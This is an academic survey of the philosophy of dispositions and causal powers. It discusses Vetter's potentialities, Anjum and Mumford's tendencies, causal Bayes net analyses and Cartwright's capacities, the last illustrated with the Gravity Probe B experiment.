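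If we compare ranges of cases by their length, the result depends on which quantity we measure. Suppose that a glass breaks in every fall of more than one metre and in no shorter fall, and consider falls of up to four metres. If we measure the cases by height, the glass breaks in 75 per cent of them. Ignoring air resistance, landing speed varies with the square root of height, so a four-metre fall ends at twice the speed of a one-metre fall. If we measure the cases by landing speed, the glass therefore breaks in only 50 per cent of them.

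Manley and Wasserman suggest borrowing a measure from physics. One candidate is the Liouville measure, which gives a volume to each set of possible positions and momenta of a system's particles. Another is objective probability, but they are doubtful about both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the measure should be accessible to people who use words like "fragile", few of whom know any statistical mechanics.

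In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter proposes replacing the infinite set with a finite one that contains the greatest variety of external circumstances. To support this, she compares two people who lose their temper about equally often. Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her, but at no other time. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout, stare or ask her to wait, or when she doesn't get the dessert she wanted. Betty seems more irascible, which suggests that the variety of cases matters as well as their number.

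A set's variety depends on how finely we sort the circumstances. If we distinguish ten kinds of packing and only one way of being unpacked, ten of the eleven kinds of case protect the glass, and its score falls to about 7 per cent. Vetter accepts some vagueness, provided that all reasonable ways of choosing the set agree about clear cases. That condition is fair, but the packed glass is a clear case, and two ways of sorting disagree about it. She therefore needs a reason to treat the ten kinds of packing as one.

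### From proportions to possibility

Vetter reached her own view through two problems with Manley and Wasserman's. The first is chance, which is also a problem for the simple analysis. If a plate has a one per cent chance of surviving any fall, however it lands, then on the standard account of conditionals there is no kind of fall in which it would break, so its score is zero even though it is obviously fragile. Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would break" with "would probably break", but then we need two thresholds, one for the probability of breaking and another for the proportion of cases.

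In Vetter's simpler repair, each case is a complete possible history centred on the plate at a particular time. The history includes the outcome, so the plate breaks in about 99 per cent of the cases where it falls. But this makes the conditionals redundant, because "it would break in this case" just means that it breaks in that case, and the analysis amounts to counting possible breakings.

The second problem is that the word "suitable" explains very little if it can mean almost any proportion between none and all. If fragility is a disposition to break when dropped, the proportion might be 70 per cent, while for Fred it is about a third. Some dispositions have no particular stimulus. A talkative person may talk when happy or sad, in company or alone, so every situation is a relevant case. Fragility may be like this too, in which case even a delicate glass breaks in perhaps less than one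 per cent of cases, since it is usually standing safely on a shelf.

Vetter's solution is to remove the stimulus from every disposition. She holds that a disposition is individuated by its manifestation alone, that is, by what it is a disposition to do. On this view, fragility is a disposition to break, and "can easily break" describes it more closely than "would break if struck". In her book *Potentiality* (2015), she calls such properties potentialities and uses them to explain possibility itself. Roughly, something is possible if some object has a potentiality for it.

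Her main argument is that the stimuli are too varied. A glass may break when a spoon hits it, when it falls, when a soprano sings at it or when pressure builds up over time. Old parchment may break at a touch, and an old wooden chair may split when someone moves it to a warmer room. These causes have little in common except that they are fairly mild and lead to breaking. No small group of them seems to define fragility, so a theory that defines it by its stimuli needs a long, untidy list. Ordinary language also supports leaving stimuli out of the definition, since the endings of words like "soluble" and "breakable" mean roughly "can be", and dictionaries define such words without conditionals.

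Fragility comes in degrees because things can break more or less easily. Vetter measures how easily a thing breaks by the proportion of all cases in which it breaks, keeping its intrinsic make-up fixed and varying everything else. She rejects measuring it by how close the nearest possible breaking is, because the block with the weak corner has one close breaking and is not thereby fragile. On her measure, champagne glasses score higher than tumblers, which score higher than bricks and steel bridges. "Fragile" applies only above some threshold, while "breakable" applies to anything that scores above zero, which is why a steel bridge that has collapsed was certainly breakable but need not have been fragile.

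Some dispositions seem to need a stimulus. Claustrophobia and a fear of heights are both dispositions to feel anxious, but they are different conditions. Vetter answers that the manifestation can include its cause, so claustrophobia is a disposition to be made anxious by enclosed spaces, and a fear of heights is a disposition to be made anxious by heights. This separates the two but moves the stimulus into the manifestation, so for such dispositions her view is closer to the standard one than it first appears.

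She is less concerned about phrases like "disposed to break when struck", because she thinks philosophers invented this use of "disposed to". In a 425-million-word collection of American English, she found 226 relevant uses of the phrase. In 221 of them the subject was an agent, and the phrase usually meant something like "willing to". None ascribed a lasting tendency to an inanimate object. These findings weaken arguments that rely on how the phrase sounds to philosophers, though a technical term can still pick out a real property.

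Wimmer (2021), in *Belief Does Not Entail a Reasoning Disposition*, argues that someone can believe a claim without being disposed to treat it as true in reasoning. He mostly assumes that only the manifestation defines a disposition, but he extends his counterexamples to the view that the stimulus also helps define it, so his conclusion does not depend on which view is right.

### Why fragile things usually break

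Saying that a glass can easily break does not explain why it usually breaks when someone hits it with a hammer. Suppose one object breaks in 760 of 1,000 blows and never otherwise. Another breaks in only 10 of the same blows, but breaks by itself in 750 other situations. Both break in 760 cases, so they are equally disposed to break, but only the first usually breaks when struck.

Vetter fills the gap with knowledge of causes. If we know that a vase is fragile, that falls typically cause things to break, and that nothing is unusual about this vase, we can reasonably believe that many kinds of fall would break it. This sensibly explains why people handle vases carefully, but the link between falling and breaking comes from the causal knowledge, not from the disposition as Vetter defines it.

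Sugar raises the same difficulty more sharply, because it dissolves almost every time someone stirs it into hot tea. Vetter attributes this regularity to the law-governed nature of dissolving, and holds that solubility itself requires only that the sugar can dissolve. She also accepts that charge and other properties that ground laws need something stronger than possibility, since two electrons don't merely have the ability to repel each other. Her account may therefore be right about the word "fragile" but of little help to someone who wants to read laws as statements of dispositions.

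Manley and Wasserman objected in 2011 that an atom does not count as disposed to remain stable just because it would remain stable in more than a negligible share of cases. Vetter replies that stability and robustness are absences of a disposition. A robust thing cannot easily break, so it must stay whole in most cases. This gives the right result, but it means that evidence for robustness has to cover far more cases than evidence for fragility, since a few varied breakages may be enough to show that a thing is fragile.

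### Habituals

Michael Fara's *Dispositions and Habituals* (2005) defines dispositions using habituals, which are sentences that allow exceptions. "Mary smokes after dinner" can be true even if Mary sometimes skips her cigarette. On Fara's account, a thing is disposed to give M in C if and only if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it gives M in C, where "it gives M in C" is a habitual. Fara is disposed to go to sleep when tired, for example, because he does go to sleep when tired, even though street noise sometimes keeps him awake. The intrinsic property requirement excludes Martin's dead wire, which may conduct when touched, but only because of the machine.

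It is hard to explain what makes the habitual true. "This juicer crushes oranges" can be true of a new juicer that has never left its box, so the sentence cannot just summarise what has happened. The obvious explanation is that the juicer is disposed to crush oranges, or that someone designed it to, but the disposition is what Fara set out to explain. In Kroll's example of the processor, "it overheats under heavy load" is false if it describes what usually happens, because the fans work. If the sentence is true despite the fans, the disposition seems to be what makes it true. Fara's account may still describe correctly how people talk, but it provides no separate way to find out which dispositions a thing has.

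### Causal Bayes nets

*A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter and Fischer 2019) applies a tool that scientists use to find causes in data. A causal Bayes net is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to its direct effects, along with probabilities that represent the strength of those effects. It distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from making it have that value by intervention, which is written do(x).

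In the simplest case, objects of a certain type are disposed to give response y to stimulus x if and only if an accurate causal model contains some context c for which:

P(y | do(x, c)) > P(y | do(c))

On this definition, an object has a disposition if bringing about the stimulus makes the response more probable in at least one set of background conditions. Putting a sugar cube in water does nothing if the cube is shrink-wrapped, but it makes dissolving more likely if the cube is bare. The bare case is enough for sugar to count as soluble, even when it is wrapped, so the definition easily handles masks such as the wrapping. It also lets researchers use standard methods of causal discovery to look for dispositions, and it covers chancy dispositions without changes.

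The weakness of the definition by possibility is that a single context is enough to satisfy it. If the Hater of Styrofoam is around, striking a styrofoam dish makes it more likely to break, so the definition implies that styrofoam dishes are disposed to break when struck. It also implies that Martin's dead wire was disposed to conduct all along. Gebharter and Fischer accept both results but grant that they are controversial. They say the Hater enables the dish to show its fragility rather than mimicking fragility.

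Concrete raises a more ordinary problem. They say that dropping a concrete block never makes it more likely to break, but dropping one from a tall building surely does. So by their definition, concrete is disposed to break when dropped. That would be acceptable as an account of "breakable", but calling something "fragile" requires more than one favourable context.

Gebharter and Fischer could appeal to degrees of fragility, since they point out that striking a thin glass gives a higher probability of breaking than striking a thick one. But that probability depends on the context. In the worked example, it is 80 per cent if we fix the glass as unpacked and zero if we fix it as packed. If we leave the packing open, it is 76 or 8 per cent, depending on how common packing is. The causal model usefully separates how the glass responds in each setting from how often each setting occurs, but it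 does not determine which of these figures measures the glass's fragility.

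## Powers that tend toward an effect without necessitating it

Bird held that a power and its stimulus necessitate the manifestation, at least when nothing interferes, while Vetter's potentialities require only that the manifestation be possible. Rani Lill Anjum and Stephen Mumford argue in *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011) and *What Tends to Be* (2018) that a power tends toward its effect, and that this tending is weaker than necessity but stronger than mere possibility. They call it dispositional modality.

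A struck match may fail to light, so its lighting is not necessary, but it is more than merely possible. In *Powers as Causal Truthmakers* (2014), Anjum and Mumford say it is logically possible for a struck match to turn into a chicken, though no match is disposed to do so.

Anjum and Mumford think Hume misled both sides of the debate about powers. He assumed that anyone who believes in powers must think that causes guarantee their effects, and then argued that there are no such guarantees. They agree with him that causes don't guarantee their effects, but deny that believing in powers requires thinking they do.

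### Adding powers together

In *A Powerful Theory of Causation* (2010), Anjum and Mumford represent each power as a vector, an arrow on a line between two opposite outcomes, such as hot and cold. The arrow points toward the outcome the power tends toward, and its length represents the power's strength. Adding the arrows gives a resultant, and an effect occurs when the resultant reaches the threshold for that effect.

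Suppose an effect has a threshold of +4. A power of +5 acting alone produces it. If a power of −3 also acts, the total is +2 and the effect does not occur. Although the first power is blocked, both powers still contribute to the outcome, as the charges on the two balls do, because the total would be −3 without the first and +5 without the second.

Anjum and Mumford borrow an example from Geach. A heater can bring a room to 25 degrees in an hour, and a refrigeration unit can bring the same room to 10. They suppose that with both running, the room reaches 15. These figures fit simple addition if the room starts at 20 degrees, since the heater then adds 5 and the refrigeration unit takes away 10. But a real heater's effect depends on how warm the room already is, so the contributions may not simply add. The model's arrows do not replace a law for how the contributions combine. Anjum and Mumford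 also accept that nobody can put a number on some thresholds, such as the one for lighting a match. In those cases, the model shows powers helping and hindering each other but gives no way to calculate the result.

Anjum and Mumford say that a threshold is not a real thing, only a way of describing the point at which an effect occurs. Reaching it then guarantees the effect by definition, so we learn nothing about causation from the guarantee. But sometimes we can measure a threshold independently, like the force needed to move a rock. Whether reaching the threshold guarantees the effect is then a real question. They think it does not, because even the resultant of the powers only disposes things toward the effect.

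### The argument from adding an interferer

Their main argument has two premises:

1. If a cause necessitated its effect, the effect would occur no matter what else we added to the cause.
2. For any ordinary cause, we could add something that would stop the effect.
3. So ordinary causes do not necessitate their effects.

Suppose a match lights because it is dry and flammable, there is oxygen, and someone strikes it. A gust of wind could have kept the match from lighting even with all four conditions present. The four conditions therefore did not guarantee the flame, even on the occasion when they produced it. Anjum and Mumford compare this with a room that contains a table, some chairs and some books. These objects do not guarantee that the room has no hippopotamus in it, because one could be there as well. By contrast, they think "if x is human, then x is mortal" stays true whatever else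 we suppose about x. Schrenk had used similar reasoning against the essentialists' laws, and Anjum and Mumford apply it to causes in general.

The argument works only if the interferer leaves the original cause intact. High humidity could also stop the match from lighting, but it would do so by making the match damp, which removes one of the four conditions. That failure would not show that the four together can fail. In the numerical example, suppose that the +5 comes from one power of +3 and another of +2. Taking away the +2 leaves +3, and adding −3 leaves +2. Both changes prevent the effect, but only the second leaves the whole original cause in place. Their best example is a lumberjack who cuts a wedge out of a tree and lets gravity bring it down. A cyclone could carry the tree off with the cut and gravity both still present.

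The second premise is meant to cover every cause, including those that seem never to fail. Hume thought that a purse of gold left at Charing Cross at noon would certainly be gone an hour later, but everyone who passed might leave it alone. Gravity is a harder case, because it always tends to draw bodies together. Anjum and Mumford answer that gravity is this tendency, not its cause. Gravity causes movement, which other forces can prevent.

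This is a reasonable answer about gravity, but they also hold that A causes B only if something could have prevented B even though A had occurred. This criterion rules out any counterexample to the second premise, because they would reclassify any link that nothing could break as non-causal. Handfield protected his thesis about intrinsic interferers in much the same way. Someone who doubts the criterion will find the argument only as strong as its examples.

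The first premise has also met objections. Lowe (2012), in *Mumford and Anjum on causal necessitarianism and antecedent strengthening*, points out that in some credible logics of conditionals, adding to the if-part can make a true conditional false. On the usual account of counterfactuals, for example, "it would break if struck" can be true while "it would break if struck while wrapped in padding" is false. But this objection helps only those who define necessitation with such a conditional. If a cause necessitates its effect only when the effect occurs in every possible situation that contains the cause, the premise is true, because those situations include ones with interferers.

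Ioannidis, Livanios and Psillos (2020), in *Causal Necessitation and Dispositional Modality*, object that we could add the absence of its effect to a cause. It would be absurd to say that boiling water together with a lack of evaporation causes evaporation. But the absurdity depends on requiring the enlarged cause to *cause* the effect. The argument they object to requires only the conditional "if the water boils and does not evaporate, it evaporates". If boiling necessitated evaporation, the if-part would be impossible, and standard logic counts a conditional with an impossible if-part as true.

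Anjum and Mumford later replied to Lowe that their test concerns only naturally occurring processes. Ioannidis and colleagues object that this is circular if "naturally possible" means whatever things are disposed to do. The objection has some basis, since Anjum and Mumford do explain natural possibility that way. But we can know, without a theory of dispositions, that wind can stop a match from lighting.

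### The total cause

Ioannidis and colleagues have a better reply, which accepts that striking a match does not necessitate a flame. They follow Mill and J. L. Mackie, who held that what we ordinarily call a cause is one part of a cluster of conditions. A short circuit, for example, starts a fire only if there is oxygen. Only the whole cluster, including negative conditions as well as positive ones, is supposed to necessitate the effect.

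Suppose an electromagnet holds an iron object still in the air by balancing its weight. If a third force pulls on the object, the object moves. Anjum and Mumford would say that the magnetic force and gravity are both still present, so they never necessitated the object's staying still. Ioannidis and colleagues answer that the total cause also included the condition that no other force was acting or, better, that any other forces cancelled out. The third force changed that condition and therefore the cause.

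Anjum and Mumford reply that however many interferers we list as absent, there could be one more that we left out. This is a good reply to a list, but the condition "no other force" excludes every interferer without listing any. They say that attempts to exclude every interferer at once assume what they are meant to prove and rule out the test that could show necessity.

They are right that the exclusion does not prove that the total cause necessitates its effect. Proving that would require a further reason, such as evidence that the relevant laws leave nothing to chance. But their own argument also fails here, because it relies on adding something to a cause without changing the cause, which is impossible when the cause already includes "and nothing else".

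Gozzano (2020), in *Necessitarianism and Dispositions*, uses the test for another purpose, to identify which factors are relevant to an effect. Two blocks of equal mass balance on a pair of scales, and adding a third block to one side tips them. He concludes that the original claim was about "these two blocks and only these two", and that the third block shows that mass is relevant to whether the scales balance. Holding a match in the left hand, by contrast, makes no difference to whether it lights, so that factor is irrelevant. The test works well for this purpose whether or not the total cause necessitates anything.

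### Absences and "nothing else"

Anjum and Mumford would also object to including "no wind" in the cause of a flame. They hold that an absence is nothing and so has no powers. If nobody waters a plant, they say, the surrounding air kills it by drawing out its moisture. Similarly, the rain, not the missing umbrella, makes a person wet. Mentioning the missing water or umbrella is still useful because it identifies a power that would have changed the outcome. Lewis would disagree with excluding absences from causes, since he let them be part of a causal basis.

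The total-cause reply doesn't depend on who is right about this. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that "no other force acts" may be true because of a positive fact, that the magnetic force and gravity are all the relevant forces there are. Alternatively, a defender could say that the cause necessitates the effect *given* the absence of interferers, without calling the absence part of the cause. Anjum and Mumford would then be right that causes alone do not necessitate their effects, but the full circumstances would, as their opponents claim.

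In the vector model, we can also state the reply by saying that all the powers acting on the thing add up to +5, rather than that a power of +5 is present. This does not mention absences. Adding a power of −3 would change the total to +2, so the condition that was supposed to necessitate the effect would no longer hold. If someone also added a power of +3, the total would still be +5 and the effect would still occur.

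"Nothing else" is a legitimate condition if it excludes all other factors or fixes what they add up to. If it means only "nothing that stops the effect", it makes the claim trivial, as similar clauses threatened to do to ceteris paribus laws. Even the legitimate version is of limited use, because a complete set of circumstances may never occur twice. As Anjum and Mumford point out, people can hardly have such a set in mind when they say that smoking causes cancer. That claim is true even though many smokers never get cancer. Anjum and Mumford's view is therefore more convincing as an account of general causal claims than as a claim about what the full circumstances leave open.

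### When nothing interferes

In the 2011 book, as Gozzano quotes it, Anjum and Mumford say that two instances of the same disposition in contexts identical in every causally relevant respect "would produce identical manifestations". They deny that this makes the manifestations necessary, but they concede most of their opponents' position. According to Ioannidis and colleagues, the 2018 book goes further by adding an "internal principle" that a power can fail to produce its effect even when the conditions are right and nothing interferes.

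Radioactive decay supports the internal principle for some powers. Of two identical samples in identical circumstances, one may decay by a certain time and the other not. Gozzano allows that defenders of necessity could limit their view to processes that do not involve chance. But Anjum and Mumford need the principle for all causes, and Ioannidis and colleagues reasonably ask why we should extend it from chancy causes to the rest. The argument from adding an interferer cannot justify this extension, because these cases involve no interferer.

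In 2010 Anjum and Mumford said that their view was compatible with determinism, on which earlier events fix everything that happens later. They argued that if determinism is true, it is because of all the conditions together, including which powers prevent which others, and not because of the nature of causation. They later argued that determinism is incompatible with free will because free will is a causal power. In *Mumford and Anjum on incompatibilism, powers and determinism*, Penelope Mackie (2014) replies that they have not justified the claim that causal powers are incompatible with determinism, and their earlier position seems to support her.

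### Tendencies, probabilities and tests

A tendency toward an effect can become stronger without making the effect more probable. In the example with a threshold of +4, strengthening the first power from +5 to +6 raises the total from +2 to +3. The tendency is now stronger, but if the outcome depends only on whether the total reaches the threshold, the probability of the effect is still zero.

A cause can even make its effect less likely. Anjum and Mumford take an example from Cartwright, who credits it to Hesslow, in which a contraceptive pill can cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which is more likely to cause it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a group of women would become pregnant without the pill, and that 6 in 10,000 pregnancies lead to thrombosis. Without the pill, the group's risk is 3 in 10,000. If the pill prevents every pregnancy but causes thrombosis in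 2 in 10,000 women, the risk falls to 2 in 10,000, even though the pill causes all the remaining cases.

This refutes the simple view that a cause always raises the overall probability of its effect, but not more careful probabilistic accounts such as Gebharter and Fischer's. Their definition requires only that a cause raise the probability of its effect in at least one context, and the pill does this among women who would not become pregnant anyway, raising their risk from zero to 2 in 10,000.

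Anjum and Mumford treat probabilities as one kind of disposition. They represent a fair coin, which they suppose is genuinely chancy, by a single arrow with two heads. The coin tends toward equal numbers of heads and tails, but any sequence is possible. We can test this tendency statistically, since 999 heads in 1,000 tosses would be strong evidence against it. If a tendency has no stated probability, there is no comparable test. When nothing interferes, both constant success and occasional failure are compatible with a mere tendency. A defender of necessity could explain the failure by chance or by an undiscovered interferer.

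We can test how strong a power is and how it combines with others, for example by removing the opposing power (the −3) and checking whether the effect then occurs. But people who think powers involve a special modality and people who don't both predict that it will. The results therefore support the claim that powers contribute to mixed outcomes, but they don't show that the contribution involves a special modality.

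Anjum and Mumford do not claim to define this modality in other terms. They offer some rules for it, using DFa for "a is disposed to be F" and ◊ for "possibly":

DFa → ◊Fa

DFa → ¬□Fa

The first rule is that a thing disposed to be F can be F, and the second is that it is not necessarily F. They add that a thing can be F without being disposed to be F. Gozzano objects to similar rules in their other work, on the grounds that defenders of necessity never thought the manifestation itself was necessary. Those defenders think that, necessarily, *if* a thing has the disposition and receives the right stimulus, it gives the manifestation. They can therefore accept all of these rules, so the rules do not establish a third modality.

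Anjum and Mumford's positive argument for powers that tend toward an effect without necessitating it appeals to experience. In *Dispositional modality* (2011), they say that we know what tendencies are like from using our own powers and from feeling other powers act on us. Someone pushing against a heavy door can feel that effort does not guarantee success. But the door's resistance is an added factor, so we cannot tell from the experience whether the push and the resistance together necessitate what happens next.

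## Cartwright's argument from shielded experiments to capacities

Cartwright's argument for powers starts from laboratory practice, whereas Anjum and Mumford appeal to what it feels like to push and be pushed. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), she holds that science's general causal claims ascribe capacities, and that scientists can measure these under suitable conditions. A capacity, in her sense, is a stable causal power that a factor carries from one setting to another and that can contribute to many different outcomes. "Aspirin relieves headaches" means that aspirin, because it is aspirin, can make headaches go away. A single headache that aspirin really cured is enough to show that it has this capacity.

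Fragility has roughly one stimulus and one manifestation, but a capacity may have no typical manifestation. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright points out that we can't tell from Coulomb's law how two charged particles will move unless we know their surroundings. Towfic Shomar built an example for her in which two electrons start at rest in a cylinder with one open end. Their repulsion drives one out into a magnetic field, which bends its path into an insulated chamber beside the cylinder. If the dimensions are right, that electron ends up closer to the other than it started.

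Her second example is a tax. Harold Hotelling studied a model economy with two goods, in which a tax on the first good changes the price that buyers pay for it by

dp₁ = tA/D

Here t is the tax per unit, and A and D depend on how the price of each good responds to the quantities of both. D is always positive, but A can be negative. With one set of invented supply and demand curves, where the goods do not affect each other, A is 2 and D is 10, so a tax of £1 raises the price by 20p. With another set, where the goods compete for both buyers and factories, A is −0.16 and D is 4.24, so the same tax lowers the price by about 4p. In the second case, firms make less of the taxed good and more of the other, and the extra supply of the other good lowers what buyers will pay for the taxed one. Cartwright says the same capacity is at work whether the price rises or falls.

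Cartwright later located the variety in the overall outcome. *Aristotelian powers* (Cartwright and Pemberton 2011) gives each power a single "canonical effect", also called its contribution, and distinguishes having a power, exercising it and the overall outcome. A body of mass M has the power to attract, and it exercises this power by pulling on another body of mass m with a force of GMm/r², even if the other body stays where it is. This is a change from 1983, when Cartwright denied that component forces exist. The newer account suits charge, whose contribution is always the force given by Coulomb's law, but it is harder to apply to the tax, because nothing in Hotelling's model corresponds to a fixed push on the price.

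### The argument

Physicists go to great trouble to find out what a factor does when nothing else disturbs it, and economists build simplified models for the same purpose. The results ought to be useless, since factors hardly ever act alone outside the laboratory. Cartwright thinks that capacities explain why they are useful. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Experimenters shield a factor from other influences to learn what it does alone.
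2. They then use the result in settings where the factor is not alone and where the regularity they found does not appear.
3. This is reasonable only if the factor carries something stable from the shielded setting to the others.
4. What it carries is a capacity.

If the laboratory regularity also held everywhere else, scientists could simply rely on it. Cartwright thinks they rarely can, because regularities usually need a stable, shielded arrangement of parts, which she calls a nomological machine.

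In *Aristotelian natures and the modern experimental method*, another chapter of *The Dappled World*, Cartwright gives a further argument, about how experimenters choose what to shield. To test Coulomb's law, they make the masses of the charged bodies as small as they can. A follower of Hume can describe this set-up without mentioning powers, but Cartwright asks what makes it the right one. She answers that small masses remove a hindrance, so that experimenters can see what the charges do by themselves.

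### Gravity Probe B

Cartwright's own example is Gravity Probe B, which a team at Stanford University was still preparing when she wrote about it. The experiment tested two predictions of general relativity about a gyroscope in orbit. The gyroscope is a spinning ball whose axis keeps pointing in the same direction if nothing turns it. According to the theory, the curvature of space-time near the Earth slowly turns the axis (the geodetic effect), and the Earth's rotation turns it a little more (frame-dragging). *Finally, results from Gravity Probe B* (2011) reports that the project took more than 47 years and cost 750 million dollars.

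In *Gravity Probe B*, Everitt, DeBra and colleagues (2011) describe the shielding. The satellite carried four quartz balls, each 38 millimetres across and less than 33 nanometres out of round. Liquid helium kept the balls at 1.8 degrees above absolute zero, and superconducting shields kept out magnetic fields. The gas pressure around the balls was less than a thousandth of what the design allowed. The experiment would have been impossible without thrusters steering the spacecraft to cancel the drag of the thin air. The team set limits on 133 possible disturbances and checked before launch that all of them were negligible.

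Even so, frame-dragging never acted alone. The geodetic effect, which is about 170 times as large, was also present, because nobody can shield a gyroscope from the Earth's mass while leaving it exposed to the Earth's rotation. The team separated the two by choosing a polar orbit, where the two effects turn the gyroscope's axis in perpendicular directions.

The shielding also failed in a way that nobody had foreseen. Patches of slightly different voltage on the balls and their housings twisted the gyroscopes. One of these torques was 200 to 500 times larger than the team had predicted from the shape of the balls. Another could turn an axis by 100 milliarcseconds in a day or two, which is more than frame-dragging does in two and a half years. (A milliarcsecond is one 3.6-millionth of a degree.) The team could not remove the patches in orbit, so it calculated their effects, using a model of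 the form:

observed drift = relativistic drift + drift from misalignment + drift from resonance

The misalignment was the angle between a ball's axis and the axis about which the spacecraft rolled. To measure its effect, the team spent part of a 46-day calibration period pointing the spacecraft at known angles to its guide star. The resonances occurred when a ball's wobble came into step with the roll. The results, in milliarcseconds per year and without the signs that give the direction, were:

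| Effect | Predicted | Measured, with one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Geodetic | 6,606.1 | 6,601.8 ± 18.3 |
| Frame-dragging | 39.2 | 37.2 ± 7.2 |

Both measurements agree with the theory. The error on frame-dragging is 19 per cent of the measured value and about fourteen times the team's target of 0.5. The individual gyroscopes gave 41.3 ± 24.6, 16.1 ± 29.7, 25.0 ± 12.1 and 49.3 ± 11.4, so the second alone could not have shown that there was any frame-dragging. The combined figure is five standard errors from zero. The review *Dragging of inertial frames by matter and waves* (2022) gives the same figure for frame-dragging and reports that the complete analysis was not ready until 2015.

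The failed shielding makes this a better example for Cartwright than a clean experiment would have been. To extract the relativistic drift, the physicists had to assume that it stayed the same while electrical torques were also turning the balls. They could partly check this by dividing the data into six periods and estimating the drift separately for each gyroscope in each period. All 24 estimates agreed with the combined result within their errors. But the physicists also relied on the rule that the relativistic drift and the drift caused by the torques add.

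### Measuring capacities with probabilities

Most sciences cannot shield a factor this well, so they look for its effects in statistics. In the 1989 book, Cartwright's starting point is that a cause C should make its effect E more probable when all of E's other causes are held fixed:

P(E | C and K) > P(E | not-C and K)

K specifies which of the other causes are present, and the inequality has to hold for every possible K. Without this condition, C and E might be correlated only because something else causes both. An investigator therefore needs to know a good deal about causes before inferring another one from probabilities.

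Holding everything else fixed is too strict. *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* explains her correction with a telephone example. Suppose a friend answers 90 per cent of the time when her phone rings. Among the occasions when it rings, she is equally likely to answer whether or not you dialled, so your dialling looks irrelevant. The mistake is to hold the ringing fixed even when your dialling caused it. Cartwright instead groups the occasions when the phone rang only because you dialled with those when it stayed silent. In that group, dialling raises the chance of an answer from zero to 90 per cent. But sorting the occasions this way requires knowing what made the phone ring each time.

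A factor with two opposing capacities, such as the contraceptive pill, requires sorting cases even more finely. The pill causes thrombosis through a chemical it produces in the body, but it also prevents thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause. Among women who would have had the chemical anyway and would have become pregnant without the pill, the statistics show only the preventive capacity. Among women who would have had neither the chemical nor a pregnancy without the pill, they show only the harmful one. Nobody can directly observe which group a woman belongs to, so Cartwright's method often specifies what we would need to know without providing a way to find it out.

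Even with perfect sorting, a rise in probability shows only that some Cs cause Es in the population under study. Cartwright acknowledges this and asks, "Who knows what happens elsewhere?" She answers that if C ever causes E by virtue of being C, it has the capacity to do so and takes that capacity into other populations. The probability of E should then rise in every properly sorted population. This is the third premise of her argument in statistical form, and figures from the first population cannot establish it. Moreover, the size of the rise in the first population measures what C would add elsewhere only if the contributions of different causes combine by a known rule, such as simple addition.

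### Whether the regularity really disappears

Critics can reject an earlier step in the argument by denying that laboratory regularities disappear outside the laboratory. Earman, Roberts and Smith argue that the laws of fundamental physics have no ceteris paribus clauses. On this view, a charged body subject to several forces still obeys a strict law, F = ma, where F is the total force. Cartwright replies that even this law holds only under shielding, because a body will not accelerate at F/m if the wind is blowing too hard. The usual answer is that the wind also exerts a force, which must be included in F. Cartwright asks what evidence there is that physicists could represent every influence on a body's motion as a force.

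Cartwright's argument does not require F = ma to have exceptions. Even if it has none, an experimenter who has measured the repulsion between two charges in isolation still has to assume that this repulsion contributes the same amount when gravity is also acting. The law relates the total force to the acceleration, but it does not determine whether one part of the total stays the same when the other parts change.

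The claim that experimenters learn what each factor does alone is harder to defend. In Cartwright's own example of supply and demand, the price of a good affects both how much firms offer and how much buyers want, and in equilibrium the two quantities must be equal. She says it does not make sense to think of either capacity acting by itself. Economists have to infer both from situations where they act together, so shielding cannot be the only way to learn about capacities.

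### Stability outside the shield

The most serious objection is that the argument does not establish stability. An experiment shows what a factor does inside the shield, but the argument works only if something about the factor stays the same outside it. The third premise is only that scientists would be unreasonable to use their results elsewhere if this were not so, and perhaps they sometimes are unreasonable.

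The best answer is evidence from settings that differ in the right ways. For frame-dragging, such evidence comes from the two LAGEOS satellites, which researchers track with lasers. The Earth's rotation should slowly turn the planes of their orbits. Nothing shields these orbits from the much larger effect of the Earth's uneven shape, so Ignazio Ciufolini and his collaborators combined data from both satellites with detailed maps of the Earth's gravity. Clifford Will's *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014) reports that they confirmed the prediction to within 10 per cent, while Everitt and colleagues put the accuracy of such measurements at 10 to 30 per cent. Two very different arrangements thus give results that fit one theory, but both are close to the Earth. Astrophysicists have also invoked frame-dragging to explain the jets of matter that shoot out from the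 centres of some galaxies, where conditions are much further from those in which anyone has measured it.

Cartwright accepts that the evidence limits how far we should generalise. In an interview with Walmsley, she said that the question is how big an induction to make, and that she would extend exact laws only to the kinds of situation where models have already worked. She thinks that claims about capacities reach further because they are less demanding. Someone who wants to get a pin out of a crack in the floorboards has no exact model of the pin, the crack and a magnet, but knows that magnets attract pins and may well try one. Relying on a capacity in this way is sensible when failure would do little harm. There is less reason for confidence when a prediction has to be precise or a mistake would do serious harm.

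Cartwright and Pemberton suggest that scientists can also look at how an effect comes about. Pulling a toilet's chain makes it flush, and repeated flushes are evidence of a regularity. Lifting the lid provides another kind of evidence, because one can see a lever, a rod and a valve and judge what each can do. Someone who still doubts that the rod opens the valve can attach a gauge and check that the rod is under stress at the right moment. A person with all this evidence can predict more than someone who has only counted flushes, for example that a longer chain would probably make no difference but that a loose bolt would. The prediction still assumes that the lever and the rod will behave in the altered cistern as they have before, but people have tested levers and rods in far more settings than any one cistern.

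### Capacities that change with their context

A capacity might also change with the context. This problem came up in a 1995 symposium on Cartwright's book, where Margaret Morrison was among the critics and Cartwright responded in *Reply to Eells, Humphrey and Morrison*. Stuart Glennan raised a related objection in *Capacities, universality and singularity* (1997), arguing that things can exercise their capacities only in certain contexts, so a cause need not raise the probability of its effect in all of them. Striking a match, for example, makes a flame more likely in air but not in a vacuum. Cartwright could reply that a vacuum is not a proper test, because the match cannot exercise its capacity there. But she would need a reason to exclude it other than that the probability does not rise. Otherwise, the claim that capacities show up in every proper test would be true by definition.

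In 1989 Cartwright had already allowed that some capacities change. An acid and a base neutralise each other, and the mixture no longer has the capacities that the acid and base had. She calls such a case an interaction, unlike that of the two balls, whose charge and mass merely produce opposite effects that cancel out. She accepts that a claim about a capacity holds only if no interaction alters that capacity, and concedes that nobody can define interactions without mentioning capacities.

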